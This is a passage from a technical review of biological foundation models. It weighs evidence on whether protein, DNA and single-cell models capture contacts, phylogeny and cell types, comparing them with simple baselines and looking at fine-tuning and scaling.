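To separate motifs from whole families, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids, then revealed more of it. Half of the nearby pairs regained their predicted contact when about 16 neighbouring amino acids were shown on each side of the segments. Revealing amino acids at random was about a third as effective. Recovery was often abrupt. In the starch-binding protein SusD, the predicted contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours shown on each side and complete with 14. Such a change fits recognition of a stored pattern better than a gradual calculation of how the chain folds. They acknowledge that the revealed stretch might sometimes have been enough to identify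 the whole protein.

A rough count of parameters also fits. Storing a 20 by 20 table for every pair of positions in 20,000 families of average length 256 would take

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{256 \times 255}{2} \times 400 \approx 261 \text{ billion}$$

numbers. If each position has only four contacts, the total falls to about 4 billion, close to the 3 billion weights at which ESM-2 stops improving much. The match could be a coincidence, since networks do not store one coupling per weight.

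Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the reading by renaming the amino acids in every sequence of a family, so that, for example, every leucine became a lysine and every lysine a glycine. Renaming doesn't change which positions vary together, and they prove that a Potts model refitted to the renamed alignment gives the same contacts. They then measured how many of each model's top contacts survived the renaming.

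| Model | All 20 renamed at random | Renamed only within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ESM-2, 650 million weights | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer, which reads alignments | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million weights | 0.056 | 0.414 |

The number of changed letters does not explain the collapse. On the protein cytochrome c, renaming amino acids within groups of similar ones changed 76 of 104 positions and kept 0.699 of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions kept 0.013. Larger versions of ESM-2 tolerated within-group renaming better but did no better under random renaming. The share of contacts that survives within-group renaming also varies between proteins, and was only 0.071 in the short domain protein G B1.

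Batra and Keluskar conclude that high precision cannot prove that a model computes contacts through coevolution. The ESM-2 result fits the motif reading. ESM-2 receives one sequence and no alignment, so it cannot recalculate the couplings and has to rely on motifs stored in pretraining, which renaming makes unrecognisable. The MSA Transformer result is more informative because that model receives the whole renamed alignment, as the Potts model does, and still loses most of its contacts.

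A remaining objection is that these networks trained only on natural proteins and may fail on sequences this strange. Batra and Keluskar measure unfamiliarity by the drop in the probability the model gives the sequence. They answer that this drop stopped growing after six amino acids had been renamed, while the contacts kept disappearing. This is a weak answer, because the sequences could have kept getting less familiar to the model after the measure reached its limit.

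Interventions inside the network also suggest that contact prediction relies on stored patterns. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs, to find the components that contact prediction needs. They conclude that detecting a motif switches on recognition of a larger domain, which then drives the prediction. This would combine the motif and family explanations. Training on structures adds information that is hard to extract from the frozen embeddings. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that features from ESMFold's folding module, which learned from solved structures, raised the AUROC for predicting relations between amino acids by up to 0.32 over ESM-2's embeddings alone.

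### The tree of life in Evo 2

For DNA, the known structure is the tree of descent. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) covers more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Its reference tree comes from the Genome Taxonomy Database, which builds the tree from 120 marker genes. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them.

For each species, Goodfire sampled random stretches of 4,000 DNA letters covering about 5% of the genome, ran them through the frozen model and took the activations from layer 24 of 32. It averaged these over the last 2,000 positions of each stretch, then over all the stretches, to get one vector of 4,096 numbers per species. Goodfire then trained a linear map from these vectors to ten coordinates, with a loss that matches the angles between species to their evolutionary distances. Kendiukhov's blood map uses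 the same loss.

Goodfire used random sampling to separate ancestry from sequence similarity. Only about 5% of one species' sample has a counterpart in another's, so direct letter-by-letter similarity contributes little.

The predicted distances correlated with the true ones at about 0.9 for branches of the tree that Goodfire left out of the fitting. Each of these branches held about 1% of the species, so its nearest relatives usually remained in the training set. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in the fitting, but this is weaker evidence, because a linear map on 4,096 numbers can place 2,400 species almost anywhere in ten dimensions.

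*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) independently found the same pattern in a much weaker form, with a correlation of 0.504 across 2,458 species where Goodfire had 0.98. A small team did the work in 4.5 days with one graphics processor. Both correlations come from species used for fitting, although the write-up suggests that they are not comparable because Goodfire's comes from held-out species. Incomplete fitting might explain part of the gap, but the agreement was also much weaker before any fitting (a rank correlation of 0.105 against 0.80), so the embeddings themselves must differ. The team took its species from three files of Evo 2's training data and used five samples per genome, which may have covered the tree unevenly and left the averages noisy.

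Random sampling does not remove the whole-genome similarities raised in the online discussion of Kendiukhov's work, and Goodfire's own analysis suggests that they matter. A model given only the genome-wide frequencies of the 340 DNA words of up to four letters predicted the ten coordinates with a correlation of about 0.9, so counting these words could recover much of the map without a neural network.

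Goodfire replies that these frequencies are real biology, shaped by mutation and natural selection, and that Evo 2 may recognise a species by its DNA much as a language model recognises an author by their style. This is plausible, since knowing the species would help the model predict the next letter. But it makes the structure less surprising, because a network can track word frequencies without representing descent.

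Two tests would narrow the question. The first would fit the same ten-coordinate map to the 340 word frequencies and compare it with Evo 2 on held-out branches. The second, which a participant in that online discussion proposed, would build a tree from the embeddings and compare its branching order with the reference tree's, because distances summarize a tree poorly.

*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that modelling which amino acids are likely at each position is different from inferring how a set of sequences descended from one another. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* reports that shuffling the sequences, which keeps only the proportions of amino acids, left protein families about as separate in the embeddings of four models.

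### Small classifiers on Evo 2 embeddings

Frozen Evo 2 embeddings also support practical classifiers. The developers' release accompanying *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) includes one that identifies exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA. The antibiotic-resistance probes of Guntoro and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what such classifiers detect.

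Guntoro and colleagues' linear probe scores every DNA letter and averages the scores over a region. A second probe, which gives more weight to informative letters, raised the AUROC from 0.888 to 0.977. The plain average probably loses signal because the region includes up to 2,000 letters on either side of the gene, so a gene of 1,000 letters may make up only a fifth of it. Without retraining, the linear probe scored 0.898 on simulated reads of about 300 letters with realistic sequencing errors.

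Each genome appears in either the training set or the test set, never both. This split does not separate gene families, and resistance genes often move between bacteria, so the training set may contain close copies of the test genes. A search against a database of known resistance genes is therefore the right baseline for the probe. The virulence probe scored 0.833, but its positive examples come from one database and its negative examples from another, so differences between the databases may account for some of the score.

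Goodfire trained a single classifier on frozen Evo 2 embeddings to identify harmful mutations across the whole human genome. The classifier uses the covariance of the embeddings across positions rather than their average, so it can capture which features occur together. If two features each appear at half the positions in a sequence, their averages are the same whether they appear at the same positions or at different ones, but their covariance is positive in the first case and negative in the second. The classifier can therefore detect combinations of features that averaging would miss, although it needs more parameters.

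### Why sequences may yield more than RNA counts

Sequence data are less noisy than single-cell RNA counts. Repeated readings of a DNA or protein sequence agree apart from rare errors, and simulated errors barely reduced the resistance probe's performance. Single-cell counts miss many RNA molecules and differ between cells of the same type.

Protein sequences also come closer to containing the answer than RNA counts do. A protein's sequence largely fixes its fold, so the information it carries about the contacts, $I(Y;X)$, is nearly all there is to know about them. The data-processing inequality therefore sets a high upper limit on what a model's embedding can carry about the contacts. RNA counts are a snapshot of a cell that many different regulatory networks could produce, so even a perfect embedding of the counts would not be enough to determine which one was at work.

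Over millions of years, natural selection has kept combinations of mutations that work, so contact between two positions in a protein leaves a trace in how they change together. The expression of two genes can rise and fall together for less specific reasons, such as both being active in the same cell type. Biologists can also check predicted contacts against thousands of solved structures, while lists of which gene regulates which are incomplete.

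Not every sequence model is a good source of structure. Thorstenson found almost no contact signal in two protein models that read from left to right, whose averaged heads reached a precision of only 0.112 and 0.023. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the Jacobian works less well on models of RNA sequences and proposes a less noisy alternative. It also reports that memorisation affects common tests of RNA structure prediction.

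## Zero-shot tests of cell models against simple baselines

Cell models have no equivalent of solved protein structures to check against, so researchers mostly judge their embeddings by how well these separate known cell types. In the strictest tests, researchers do no training on the new data, because a laboratory exploring an unlabelled tissue has no labels to fine-tune on. Rosenfield, Lu and colleagues add, in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology*, that developers are building these models into cell atlases and software packages whose users may never train anything themselves.

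### scGPT and Geneformer on five datasets

Kedzierska and colleagues embedded cells from five human datasets with scGPT and the early six-layer Geneformer. The datasets were pancreas cells from five sources, two collections of 12,000 and 95,000 blood cells, an immune atlas covering many tissues, and Tabula Sapiens. The tissues and laboratory methods resembled those in the pretraining data, which should have helped the models. The baselines were the 2,000 most variable genes, scVI and Harmony.

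Their score for separating cell types, AvgBIO, is the mean of three measures. Two of them, the adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information, compare clusters with the known cell types. The third is the silhouette width. For one cell, let $a$ be its average distance to cells of its own type and $b$ its average distance to cells of the nearest other type. Then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

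which the authors rescale so that 0.5 means overlapping types and 1 means well-separated ones. They clustered each embedding at 20 resolutions and kept the one that best matched the known types. A biologist without labels can't do that, so all the methods probably look better here than they would in real discovery work.

Both models had lower median scores than all three baselines. scGPT beat every baseline on the 12,000 blood cells but lost to scVI and Harmony on the other four datasets. The gap was narrower on silhouette width alone, where scGPT roughly matched scVI on three datasets.

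Kedzierska and colleagues scored batch mixing by applying the silhouette to batches within each cell type and taking $1-|s|$, so that 1 means perfect mixing. They averaged this with a second score that compares how much of the variation between cells batch explains in the embeddings and in the original data. Geneformer ranked last, and batch explained more of the variation in its embeddings than in the original data. In the pancreas data, scGPT mixed experiments that used the same technique but mostly failed to mix those that used different techniques. scVI and Harmony outperformed scGPT except on the two datasets from its pretraining corpus, the immune atlas and Tabula Sapiens.

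The 2,000 variable genes had the best batch-mixing scores on every dataset, although this baseline does nothing to correct for batch. Kedzierska and colleagues attribute this to computing the scores in the full number of dimensions. The effect can be large. Suppose the centers of two batches of one cell type lie 10 units apart, and cells vary randomly in every dimension with a standard deviation of 1 unit. In 10 dimensions, two cells are typically $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ units apart within a batch and $\sqrt{120} \approx 11.0$ units apart across batches. This gives $s \approx 0.59$ and a mixing score of 0.41. In 2,000 dimensions the distances are 63.2 and 64.0, so $s \approx 0.01$ and the mixing score is 0.99, although the batch centers are still 10 units apart.

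The batch result is therefore weak evidence about raw expression. The same effect pulls the cell-type silhouette towards 0.5, which puts the raw genes at a disadvantage, so their lead over both models in separating cell types is more convincing.

### Did the models learn their own pretraining task?

The embeddings could be poor because filling in hidden genes is the wrong training for describing whole cells, or because the models never learned to fill them in. To find out, Kedzierska and colleagues had scGPT and Geneformer reconstruct each cell's expression with no genes hidden, so the input contained the right answers. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the average bin for every gene and had a larger error than a baseline that always predicts the mean. Adding the cell embedding helped only slightly. Geneformer's predicted gene rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with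 the true rankings across datasets, and 0.95 at best, but sometimes included genes that were absent from the cell.

This test is harsher on scGPT than it looks, because scGPT's pretraining loss counts only the hidden genes, so nothing in training rewarded the model for copying visible values. A poor score on hidden genes would be stronger evidence that it failed to learn its pretraining task.

scGPT separated cell types poorly even in test data it had seen during pretraining. Geneformer performed about the same on the part of the pancreas dataset included in its pretraining data as on the part it had not seen. More pretraining data helped only up to a point. The scGPT version trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells scored slightly higher than the version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues, even on datasets that included other tissues.

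These results concern software from late 2023, but a newer and broader benchmark by another group gave similar results. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that zero-shot embeddings rarely beat PCA on 2,000 variable genes at clustering, at ordering cells along a developmental path, or on spatial data, which record where in a tissue each measurement was taken. However, many of the models beat raw expression when only one cell per type was labelled. This fits the theory of frozen features, which predicts that a compressed representation helps most when labels are scarce.

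### Ranked genes and a linear classifier

Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, built stronger baselines and compared them with newer models, mainly TranscriptFormer, a generative cell model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. They also tested the 316-million-parameter Geneformer, a pretrained scVI, and Universal Cell Embeddings (UCE), which represents genes by the proteins they encode. They kept every model frozen and extracted the embeddings themselves, using the same training and test cells for each method. Their classifiers learn from labelled cells, so the comparison tests frozen features, not label-free discovery.

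Their preprocessing treats each cell separately. It ranks the cell's $G$ genes by expression and converts the rank $R_j$ of gene $j$ to a score

$$S_j = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{R_j}{G+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. A gene in the middle of the ranking gets 0, and one at the 84th percentile gets about 1. The procedure first divides by the cell's total count and takes a logarithm, but neither step changes the order of the genes within a cell. The baseline therefore starts from much the same information as Geneformer, apart from Geneformer's scaling of each gene.

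The simplest classifier, scTOP, averages the training cells of each type into a reference vector $\xi^{\mu}$ and calculates

$$a^{\mu} = \sum_{\nu} [A^{-1}]_{\mu\nu}\,(\xi^{\nu}\cdot S), \qquad A_{\mu\nu} = \xi^{\mu}\cdot\xi^{\nu}.$$

The cell gets the label with the largest score, where the scores are the coefficients that best rebuild the cell as a weighted sum of the reference vectors. Suppose two reference vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, as would be typical of closely related types. A cell identical to the first has dot products of 1 and 0.9 with them, which barely distinguishes the two types. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$, where $A$ is the matrix of dot products between reference vectors, turns these into 1 and 0.

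On human tissues, scTOP alone did worse than the foundation models, so Souza and Mehta added more steps. They kept the 22,000 genes that differ most between the labelled types, reduced these to 220 principal components and trained a logistic regression.

| Task | Classifier on expression | Classifier on embeddings | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testis cell types, carried between eight mammals | scTOP | Logistic regression | 0.679 for expression, 0.639 for Geneformer, 0.515 for TranscriptFormer |
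| Cell types in 26 human tissues (Tabula Sapiens 2.0) | Gene selection, PCA, logistic regression | Logistic regression | 0.887 for expression, 0.911 for TranscriptFormer |
| Cells infected with SARS-CoV-2 | The same steps, with a separate logistic regression in each of about 13 clusters | One logistic regression | 0.850 for expression, with TranscriptFormer close to it |

In the cross-species test, a classifier learns testis cell types from one mammal and labels the cells of all eight. scTOP had the highest average, ahead of UCE and scVI, and was the best method for six of the eight source species. It used only the genes that have a counterpart in both species, roughly 9,000 to 15,600, compared with 34,168 in the human data.

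Two features of the comparison weaken Souza and Mehta's conclusion that broader evolutionary pretraining does not improve generalisation. They used the human-only version of TranscriptFormer, although a version trained on twelve species exists. The classifiers also differ, and a rule based on cell-type averages may carry over between species better than a logistic regression, whatever the input. Running scTOP on the embeddings would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the input.

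The infection test has a similar imbalance. Healthy and infected cells of one type are very similar, and the signs of infection vary between types, so Souza and Mehta trained a separate classifier on the expression data for each cluster of similar cells, but they trained a single classifier on the embeddings for all cells. Training and test cells also came from the same donor each time, so the score of 0.850 does not measure performance on a new patient.

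On the human tissues, both sides used logistic regression. The foundation model, TranscriptFormer, scored higher on 294 of the 330 combinations of tissue and cell type, and the simple pipeline scored higher on 31. The average difference was small, at 0.027, but it was consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Souza and Mehta also chose the number of genes and components by trying several settings on the same dataset, though most settings gave similar results. The claim in the paper's title that simple models outperform foundation models fits the mammal test much better than this one.

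In the heart data, scTOP labelled some smooth muscle cells as red blood cells or monocytes, which are only distantly related to them. The smooth muscle cells formed two groups that differed in how many genes the sequencing had detected, and scTOP mostly got only one group right. Ranking genes within each cell therefore does not remove the effect of measurement quality, which the extra steps had to overcome.

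Souza and Mehta attribute the success of linear methods to the geometry of the data. They compared the straight-line distance between two cells with the distance along a chain of neighbouring cells. These can differ greatly on a curled surface, where points on adjacent layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The correlation between the two distances was above 0.9 in the human testis data, and the lowest value for any Tabula Sapiens tissue was 0.55, in the ear, so the data are fairly flat overall. But a correlation over all pairs mostly reflects distances between very different cells, whereas the errors concentrate among similar ones. Of the 20 combinations on which the pipeline did worst, 12 involved T cells or natural killer cells.

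The simple pipeline also takes much less computation. TranscriptFormer embedded 20 to 45 cells per second on a GPU, while Souza and Mehta estimate that scTOP handles at least 10,000 per second on a CPU. For many laboratories, this difference would outweigh TranscriptFormer's gain of 0.024 in macro-F1.

### Frozen encoders that beat their baselines

Yesiloglu, Mostafa and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for frozen cell models in *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography*. Their model, scVision, turns each cell into a picture of 104 by 104 pixels, enough for 10,816 genes. An algorithm places genes whose expression rises and falls together near one another, in the same layout for every cell. The network has about 85 million weights and learned from 72 million human cells by filling in the hidden 75% of each picture.

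Yesiloglu and colleagues tested on six studies that they had kept entirely out of pretraining. They assigned each test cell the majority label of its 20 nearest neighbours among labelled cells from other studies. The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the six studies. scFoundation is another large cell transformer. The classical methods include logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

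| Test study | scVision | scFoundation | scGPT | Geneformer | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovary | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Brain cortex with a developmental abnormality | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Small intestine, Crohn's disease | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Kidney cortex | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 | |

scVision had a macro-F1 of 0.56 on the kidney, compared with 0.50 for logistic regression, and it also led on the other two studies. The older models did better here than in the tests by Kedzierska and colleagues. scGPT beat the best classical method on the ovary and the cortex, and Geneformer beat it on the cortex.

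scVision's developers ran this comparison themselves. They gave each of seven classical methods its own type of classifier, trained on the same labelled cells, so the nearest-neighbour rule did not limit them. But the classical methods used the raw values of highly variable genes, which carry differences between studies into the classifier. Souza and Mehta's ranking step is meant to reduce such differences. Neither group tested the other's best method, so it is unknown whether scVision would beat ranked expression on studies that neither method had seen.

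scVision's advantage was largest with few labels. On the kidney, one labelled cell per type gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.27, and the best classical method needed fifty to reach 0.25. With fifty labelled cells per type, the scores were 0.34 and 0.30.

Yesiloglu and colleagues credit the gene layout for much of the gain because shuffling the pixels lowered balanced accuracy on the Crohn's data from 0.52 to 0.29. But the network was pretrained on images with the original layout, so shuffling would lower its accuracy whether or not that layout was a good one. Pretraining a second network on a random layout would be a fairer test. A more useful comparison is with a small neural network trained directly on the pixel values, which reached 0.46, so the pretrained encoder added about 0.06.

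scVI, scGPT and scVision were nearly tied at grouping cells across studies. On eight atlases, their combined scores for preserving cell types and mixing studies were 0.520, 0.520 and 0.519. Yesiloglu and colleagues trained scVI on each atlas and gave it each cell's study label, so the frozen scGPT and scVision did well to match it. Harmony scored 0.38, below the 0.41 of uncorrected principal components. Harmony is designed to improve on those components, and it was a strong baseline for Kedzierska and colleagues, so its settings here may have been poor.

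The models' performance on poor data depends on what is wrong with the data. When Yesiloglu and colleagues removed 70% of the genes from the cells of a cystic fibrosis study, scVision kept a macro-F1 of 0.33, while nearest neighbours on raw genes fell from 0.11 to 0.02. When they cut the counts to a tenth, scGPT led with 0.28 and scVision fell to 0.20. scVision encodes expression as brightness, so shallow sequencing darkens the whole image.

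GB-JEPA offers weaker support. In *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained the model to predict an internal summary of a block of related genes from the rest of the cell, rather than each gene's expression. They then fitted a classifier to its frozen embeddings on nine datasets, using five labelled cells per type.

| Method | Mean macro-F1 |
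|---|---|
| Nicheformer | 67.3% |
| scFoundation | 66.2% |
| CellPLM | 65.3% |
| scMulan | 63.8% |
| GB-JEPA | 61.6% |
| UMAP | 52.4% |
| scGPT | 52.0% |
| scVI | 49.3% |
| Geneformer | 40.0% |
| LangCell | 32.3% |

Five pretrained models beat both scVI and UMAP, which is mainly used to draw maps of cells. The other three did not beat UMAP. GB-JEPA came fifth overall, though it ranked first on the pancreas data and second on the cortex data, the two datasets its developers focus on. The table doesn't include raw expression or principal components, the baselines that did best elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the leading models improve on them.

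Wang and colleagues were unusually careful about pretraining overlap. They searched their corpus for the sources of the test data, removed 86,843 cells from the one matching study they could locate, and found no exact copies of those cells among the remaining 22 million. They did not audit the other models in the same way, so some of those models may have trained on the test cells, and GB-JEPA's fifth place may slightly understate its relative performance.

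Geneformer's rank varies widely between these studies. It came last in the tests by Kedzierska and colleagues, ninth of ten in the GB-JEPA table, and first among the foundation models at transferring labels between mammals. Geneformer versions range from 10 million to 316 million weights, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

### One vector from a whole network

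All of these comparisons score a single vector per cell, which is the right test for somebody who wants to download a model and use its embeddings. A low score doesn't show that the network lacks the information, because that information may be in the vectors of individual genes, in earlier layers or in the attention maps. ESM-1b's protein contact predictions, for example, came from its attention maps.

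Even the choice of summary vector affects the score. Yesiloglu and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.498 by averaging the vectors for all parts of the image and 0.471 by using the special summary token found in many transformers. This difference is about as large as TranscriptFormer's lead over the simple pipeline on human tissues.

Wang and colleagues showed that a network can get better at its training task without producing a better cell vector. They trained versions of one network with different objectives and tracked the effective rank of the cell embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which cells differ. Training loss fell in every version, but effective rank rose only when the network predicted blocks of genes, from about 19 to nearly 40. It stayed near 19 when the network predicted genes one by one and ended below 10 when it reconstructed expression. This supports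 the suspicion of Kedzierska and colleagues that filling in genes is poor training for describing whole cells. The objectives differed less in classification, where macro-F1 averaged over two datasets was 0.835 for block prediction and 0.797 for reconstruction.

Souza and Mehta also tested TranscriptFormer without using its embedding. They took the model's probabilities for which genes appear together with each of five transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and compared its top genes with STRING, a database of protein associations. Among the 25 highest-ranked genes per factor, STRING supported 62% of TranscriptFormer's, compared with 75% of those from simple counts of which genes appear together. The model again had no advantage, but STRING's combined score draws partly on co-expression, which favours a method that counts it directly.

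### Searching embeddings without a question

Cell-type benchmarks measure how well a model recovers categories that biologists already know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to discovery in *Operationalizing open-ended biological discovery across single-cell representations*. Their system, PROSPECTor, searches a dataset for recurring groups of cells, gradual trends, rare states and sets of genes that act together, without access to the donors' diagnoses. It turns each finding into a fixed list of weighted genes. Once the lists are fixed, the researchers reveal the diagnoses in a study kept out of the search and check whether each list separates patients from healthy donors.

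The comparison used four studies of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and held out each study in turn. It searched principal components of variable genes and the frozen embeddings of six models: scGPT, Geneformer, scFoundation, UCE, Tahoe-X1 and STATE.

| Search | Final candidates | Associated with disease in the held-out study |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components only | 16 | 5 |
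| Principal components and six models | 64 | 10 |

Adding the models doubled the number of supported findings but quadrupled the number of candidates, so the success rate fell from 31% to 16%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the time and money needed to follow up each candidate, which are much lower for computer checks on public data than for laboratory experiments.

The foundation models did contribute different findings, as five of their six supported candidates appeared in no other representation. One of the six came from UCE, whose cell neighbourhoods had almost no overlap with the others. That candidate's gene list separated patients from healthy donors with an AUROC of 0.83 in a held-out study of 60 people. Zhang and colleagues drew this example from the fold with the most supported candidates from foundation models, so it shows the approach at its best.

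Searching six more spaces would probably turn up more candidates even if pretraining had taught the models nothing. Raising the number of variable genes from 2,000 to 3,000 left a median overlap of only 0.122 between the candidates from the principal components, so searching several versions of this baseline might also have added findings. Fibrosis also changes the expression of many genes in the lung, so a gene list can fairly easily separate patients from healthy donors. Running the same search over six untrained networks, or six variants of the principal components, would show how many of the extra findings depend on pretraining.

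## Frozen features compared with fine-tuning

Comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same model can help show whether the frozen model scores poorly because the network lacks the information or because the readout misses it, as long as only the amount of training changes. The most systematic comparisons use protein models, but some of them change the readout as well as the weights.

### How LoRA changes a frozen matrix

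LoRA's low-rank correction turns a frozen matrix $W$ into

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. For a 512 by 512 matrix at rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 512 columns, and $B$ has 512 rows and 8 columns. Training therefore adjusts $2 \times 512 \times 8 = 8{,}192$ numbers instead of $512^2 = 262{,}144$, or about 3% as many. Given an input vector, $A$ computes eight weighted sums of its entries, and $B$ converts them into 512 numbers that the layer adds to its usual output.

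*Harnessing the Power of Single-Cell Large Language Models with Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (He et al., 2025) applies low-rank corrections only to the query and value matrices. At rank 8, that would mean training 196,608 parameters across scGPT's 12 layers, less than 1% of the model.

$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the network is identical to the pretrained one before training. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and $\eta$ the step size. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning first changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. With LoRA, the gradient for $A$ contains a factor of $B$ and is zero at first, so only $B$ moves. The matrix changes by

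$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\,A^{\top}A .$$

This is the full fine-tuning step restricted to the eight input combinations that $A$ happens to start with. Later steps also change $A$, so training can find more useful combinations.

A small correction works only if the frozen layers already compute something useful. *3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026) reports training rank-8 corrections inside an image network with random weights. The network gave nearly the same output vector for eight test images of cells, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.99 between every pair. With full fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.98 or higher for cells with the same structure and 0.79 to 0.93 for cells with different structures. A good LoRA result is therefore some evidence that pretraining produced useful features, but not proof, because Gröger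 and colleagues found that even a smaller adaptor can store an arbitrary lookup table.

### Protein models on eight tasks

In *Fine-tuning protein language models boosts predictions across diverse tasks*, Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost (2024) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of eight models from the ESM-2, ProtT5 and Ankh families. The eight tasks included predicting a protein's melting temperature, its location in the cell and the effects of mutations. In both conditions, a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units made the prediction. Fine-tuning lowered the score in only five of the 64 combinations of model and task. Four of those involved Ankh, and the fifth came from an unstable training run.

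LoRA gave similar improvements with fewer computing resources. Training the 3-billion-weight ESM-2 was about 4.5 times as fast with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, although LoRA was slightly slower for the smallest model, which has 8 million weights. On predicting which parts of a protein lack a fixed structure, ProtT5 with LoRA reached a rank correlation of 0.736 after training 2.5 million of its 1.2 billion weights. A fully tuned ESM-2 with 150 million weights reached 0.742, and a frozen ProtT5 with the same readout as the LoRA version reached 0.72.

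Fine-tuning improved predictions of secondary structure, the local folding of a chain into helices and strands, by at most 1.2 percentage points. Schmirler and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already captured secondary structure, or that the task is close to its maximum achievable accuracy. Fine-tuning helped most on three datasets, each made up of mutants of a single protein. Part of that gain may arise because they averaged the frozen model's vectors over all positions in the protein. In one dataset, the mutations fall within a window of 28 positions in a protein of about 736, so averaging over the whole chain probably dilutes their effect.

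Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost (2023) separated the effect of the readout from that of the weights in an earlier study of cell location, *Evaluating task specific finetuning for protein language models*. All three versions in the table use ProtT5 to assign proteins to one of ten locations.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights, plain average over positions | 61.3% |
| Frozen weights, learned weighted average | 65.2% |
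| LoRA, plain average over positions | 66.2% |

LoRA gained 4.9 points over the plain frozen readout, but a readout that used a learned average gained 3.9 of those points without changing the model's weights. The signal that directs a protein to its location often lies near the start of the chain, and the learned average can emphasize that part. Most of the information that fine-tuning appeared to add was therefore already in the frozen model.

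The larger study has a related weakness. For ESM-2, the frozen readout averaged the vectors over positions, while the tuned version used the vector of a special marker at the start of the sequence. Some of the reported gain from fine-tuning may come from that difference.

Newer models give a similar picture of LoRA. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, combined rank-8 LoRA with storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each, which cut peak memory use by 63% on average. Scores were generally within 5% of those from full fine-tuning. They also compared the internal vectors of the original and tuned models with centred kernel alignment,

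$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors for the same amino acids, centred on their averages, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. In most models it stayed close to 1 in the early layers and fell in the middle and late ones, and LoRA changed the vectors less than full fine-tuning did. Tuning therefore mostly altered the layers that a standard readout depends on, and left the early processing of the sequence nearly intact.

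### What longer pretraining improves

If a frozen model predicts a property because it learned biology in pretraining, more pretraining should improve the prediction. *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 370 experiments on frozen protein models. The experiments used ESM transformers and CARP convolutional networks, and varied model size, the layer read and, for CARP, pretraining length. The controls were a one-hot encoding of the sequence (a 1 for the amino acid present at each position and 0 for the rest), a network with random weights, and a network with its pretrained weights shuffled.

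The table gives their scores for ESM-1b, using a linear model on its last layer. All scores are rank correlations except the one for secondary structure, which is an accuracy. The fine-tuned scores come from a separate study of the CARP networks and are missing for secondary structure. GB1 is a small domain that binds antibodies, and AAV is the shell protein of a virus used in gene therapy.

| Task | Labelled training proteins | One-hot | Random weights | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
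|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 8,678 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.82 | |
| Melting temperature | 22,335 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| AAV, trained on up to two mutations, tested on more | 28,626 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GB1, trained on weak variants, tested on strong ones | 4,580 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AAV, trained on single mutations, tested on more | 1,053 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
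| GB1, trained on up to two mutations, tested on more | 381 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Secondary structure was the only task that improved with all three kinds of scaling. Accuracy rose with model size and layer depth. Among CARP checkpoints saved during pretraining, those that were better at filling in hidden amino acids were also better at predicting secondary structure, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 on each of three test sets.

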